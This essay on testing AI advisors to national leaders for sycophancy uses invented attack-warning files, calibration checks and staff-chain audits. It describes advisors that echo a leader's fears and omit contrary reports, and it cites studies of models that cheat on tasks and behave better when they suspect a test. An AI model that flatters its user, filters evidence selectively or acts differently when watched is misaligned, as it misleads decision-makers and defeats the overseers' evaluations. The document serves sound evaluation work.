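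Testers write a file of twenty reports about a rival state, ten pointing toward an attack and ten pointing against one. Experts check that the two sets are about equally strong. Each leader then asks the advisor for a one-page brief and the probability of an attack within 30 days.

Everything else stays the same, including the leader's goal. Each request also states that the leader has seen nothing beyond the file, so the leader's opinion adds no evidence. The advisor starts each conversation with no memory of the others.

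Testers record the probability, the reports the brief mentions, and how far down the first reassuring report appears, since a busy leader may read only the top. The leader then objects without offering new evidence, either by repeating their view more firmly or, if they don't have one, by asking, "Are you sure?"

| | Leader fears attack | Leader gives no view | Leader doubts attack |
|---|---|---|---|
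| Probability of attack | 62% | 40% | 25% |
| Reports against an attack mentioned | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reports for an attack mentioned | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Place of the first report against an attack | 8th | 2nd | 1st |
| Probability after the leader objects | 70% | 41% | 19% |

We can tell that this advisor has failed without knowing whether the rival will attack. It gave estimates of 62% and 25% from identical evidence, so at least one is off by 18.5 points or more. The 37-point gap between them measures how far the advisor echoes the leader.

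Expressing the gap in odds is also useful. Moving from 25% to 62% multiplies the odds of attack by about 4.9, and four alarms in the ten-indicator example multiplied them by 5.1, so the leader's opinion had almost as much influence as four alarms. An echo that looks small in percentage points can also be large in odds. If an advisor tells a fearful leader 4% and a doubtful one 1%, the gap is only 3 points, but the fearful leader's odds are roughly four times as high. If an alert makes sense above 2%, as in the earlier example, only the fearful leader would order one.

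Counting the reports reveals a failure that the stated probabilities can hide. Suppose the developers made the advisor state 40% to everyone but left the rest of each brief unchanged. If each report had a likelihood ratio of 3/2 or 2/3, leaders who started at 40% and assumed their brief included every report in the file would end up at 84% if they were fearful and 16% if they were doubtful.

Testers should count both the reassuring and the alarming reports that the advisor passes on, because a doubtful leader most needs to see the alarming ones. The advisor gave that leader eight of the ten reassuring reports but left out half of the alarming ones, so it would look thorough if testers counted only the reassuring reports.

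In the table, pushback without evidence widened the gap from 37 to 51 points. A further round should include real evidence, such as a confirmed report that the rival's troops have returned to barracks. The advisor should then lower its estimate for all three leaders. Pulipaka and colleagues found no model that refused to revise its view when the evidence changed, but training against sycophancy has made smaller models worse at doing so.

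### Telling an echo from noise

If the stated probability typically varied by 12 points from run to run, the gap between the versions would have a standard error of about 4 points after twenty runs of each. That is precise enough to establish a 37-point gap but not a 5-point one. Testers also need many different files, since an advisor might confirm fears about missiles but not about troop movements.

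Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. Testers can measure this by writing the neutral request in several ways and seeing how much the estimates differ. These differences should go in either direction regardless of the leader's view, whereas a model that echoes the leader shifts its estimates toward that view.

Much of the marking could be automated. If every report contains a distinctive detail, such as the name of a regiment, a program can check which reports reached the brief. A person would still have to check whether the brief described them fairly. Batzner and colleagues warn that using a language model as the judge adds that model's own biases.

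A garbled brief might not echo the leader's fears, so testers should also check that each brief is usable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reran ELEPHANT on models at different stages of training and reported separate results for coherent, relevant answers, because many answers from the earliest stage were degenerate.

### Files in which the attack is real

An advisor that told every leader the chance of an attack was 10% would have a gap of zero and could still list every report. To catch it, testers need files whose outcomes they know, including some that end in an attack. The next table compares four invented advisors on a set of files, half of which end in an attack. Whatever the outcome, half the leaders fear an attack and half doubt it. As in the training example, a lower squared error is better.

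| Advisor | Gap between fearful and doubtful leaders | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0 points | 0.41 |
| Says 62% to fearful leaders and 25% to doubtful ones | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Always says 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| Says 75% before attacks and 20% otherwise | 0 points | 0.05 |

The advisor that always reassures does worst, and the one that echoes its leader does worse than one that always says 50%. Only the last advisor is useful.

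These scores depend heavily on the share of files that end in an attack. If only one file in 100 did, the advisor that always says 10% would have an error of 0.018, while the last advisor's error would be 0.040. A test built from ordinary weeks could therefore favour an advisor that never gives warning. Testers should report the results for attack files separately. They should also tell the advisor how common attacks are in the set, because otherwise it could reasonably assume that attacks are rare.

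Testers can also use known outcomes to check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an advisor gives a 20% chance of attack to many files, about a fifth of them should end in an attack. This check needs many files because, even with a perfectly calibrated advisor, 50 files rated at 20% could include anywhere from about 5 to 15 attacks by chance.

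Archives have revealed what the rival intended in few past cases, so testers would have to invent many of the files. Whoever writes a file decides what an attack looks like. KGB analysts who believed that American superiority would lead to an attack would have written files in which it did, and a model with the same false premise would have passed. People with different views of the rival should therefore write the files, and testers should check whether the advisor does well on only one writer's files.

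### Disguising famous cases

A test file in which a satellite reports five missiles on a September night would mostly test whether the model can recall the Stanislav Petrov incident. Training data contains many accounts of it, and nearly all stress that the alarm was false.

Changing the names and the date may not be enough to disguise the incident, because the detail of five missiles is famous. Changing the number to 200 would also change the evidence, making it more likely that the attack in the file is real. Testers could instead move the problem to another setting, such as a naval radar that reports far fewer aircraft than an attacker would send. They could then ask the model, in a separate conversation, which historical event the file resembles, and discard the file if it answers correctly.

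A more revealing check is to write a second version in which the other sensors confirm the attack. An advisor that uses the evidence will sharply raise its estimate of the chance that the attack is real, while one that relies on how the famous case ended will still call the alarm false.

The files must also stay secret, or later models may train on them. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues did not release their full set of 400 scenarios. Testers can also use events that happened after a model's training ended, but only until developers train the next model.

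### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but in Anthropic's own audits, which examined the model's internal activity, 43% of transcripts were scored as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

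cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and cheating on a task is different from agreeing with a leader.

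Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models also recognise tests, and that within a few months they went from almost never doing so to doing so nearly as often as American models.

If an advisor recognizes when it is being tested, the test could miss almost all of its echo. Suppose an advisor suspected a test in 96% of runs and ignored the leader's view in all of those, but had a 37-point gap in the other 4%. The average gap would be only 1.5 points, and the advisor would pass.

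Testers can run everything twice, as in the cheating experiment, with one run including a line that says it is a test. If the gap is smaller with the line, the advisor's good results are unreliable. If nothing changes, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have treated both runs as tests.

A test that replays real work would be harder for a model to recognise, because almost everything in it would be authentic. After an official has asked the advisor about a real file, staff could resubmit the request with the official's opinion reversed. They would have to keep the replayed conversations out of the advisor's memory so that the false opinion did not shape its later advice.

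### Testing the system that leaders use

A model's published score may not apply to the product in a leader's office. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares answers from a chat website with answers from the same models through the interface that programmers use, and reports that they differ in sycophancy. A military product may add its own instructions, search tools and stored notes about its users, and such notes have made models far more likely to repeat a user's mistake. Testers should therefore examine the complete system, including a realistic record of the leader's past opinions.

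Outsiders can test the public version of a model but not a classified system built on it, because they cannot see the instructions, files and notes that surround the model on a secret network. Publishing the test method would help, because outside experts could criticise it before cleared staff used it. Boyce and colleagues have published MilBench's prompt, rubrics and statistical script for other military colleges to use.

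### Testing the staff as well as the model

An advisor can pass every test of the model alone and still leave the leader misinformed if staff filter its reports. Suppose the reports pass through three officers, each of whom keeps 90% of the alarming ones and 70% of the reassuring ones. If there were ten of each to start with, about seven alarming reports and three reassuring ones would reach the leader, even though no officer had cut very much.

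Testing the whole chain from the AI advisor to the leader requires an exercise with human participants. Testers would give many staff teams the same file of reports and the same AI advisor, but tell some teams that the leader expects an attack and others that the leader doubts it. They would then count how many of the reports appear in the AI advisor's brief, in the analysts' assessment and in what the leader hears. Comparing the counts would show whether the AI advisor or the staff left reports out.

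Such an exercise takes far more resources than testing a model. A team can't forget the file and start again, so testers would have to compare different teams, which disagree for many reasons. If their estimates typically varied by 20 points, testers would need about 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. The largest comparison described earlier between models and national security experts had 21 teams in total.

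A cheaper method is to audit old files. Auditors could pick ten reports from each file that contradicted the prevailing view and look for them in every later document. Because the work is already finished, the staff cannot behave better because they are being audited. The audit would show where the reports stopped appearing, but not whether the leader's opinion was the reason.

### Who could run the tests

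Boyce and colleagues want the War College to become the institutional evaluator of commercial AI for senior military education and strategic uses. The College has experienced examiners, and its students could serve as the staff teams in a test of the whole chain. It would first need to start scoring how models respond to pressure, both when the examiner is wrong and when the examiner is right.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* calls for routine testing and auditing, and suggests that defence agencies, policymakers, diplomats and AI developers use its benchmark before deploying a model. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* urges the US administration to extend the model evaluations in its AI Action Plan to foreign policy. These recommendations do not oblige any agency or laboratory to check whether an advisor echoes its user.

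AISI already tests models before release and could add a paired-stance test. Classified systems need testers who have access to them. According to Boyce and colleagues, the testing company Scale AI began a partnership with the Pentagon's AI office in 2024 that covers classified applications.

Developers should not see the test files before the test. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their automated judge to train models, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge without necessarily becoming less sycophantic. The office that uses the advisor is also a poor choice to run the test, since a leader who likes the advisor's answers has little reason to check whether they simply repeat what the leader already believes.

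The testers also need the authority to delay a system, because a developer may otherwise overrule their doubts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.
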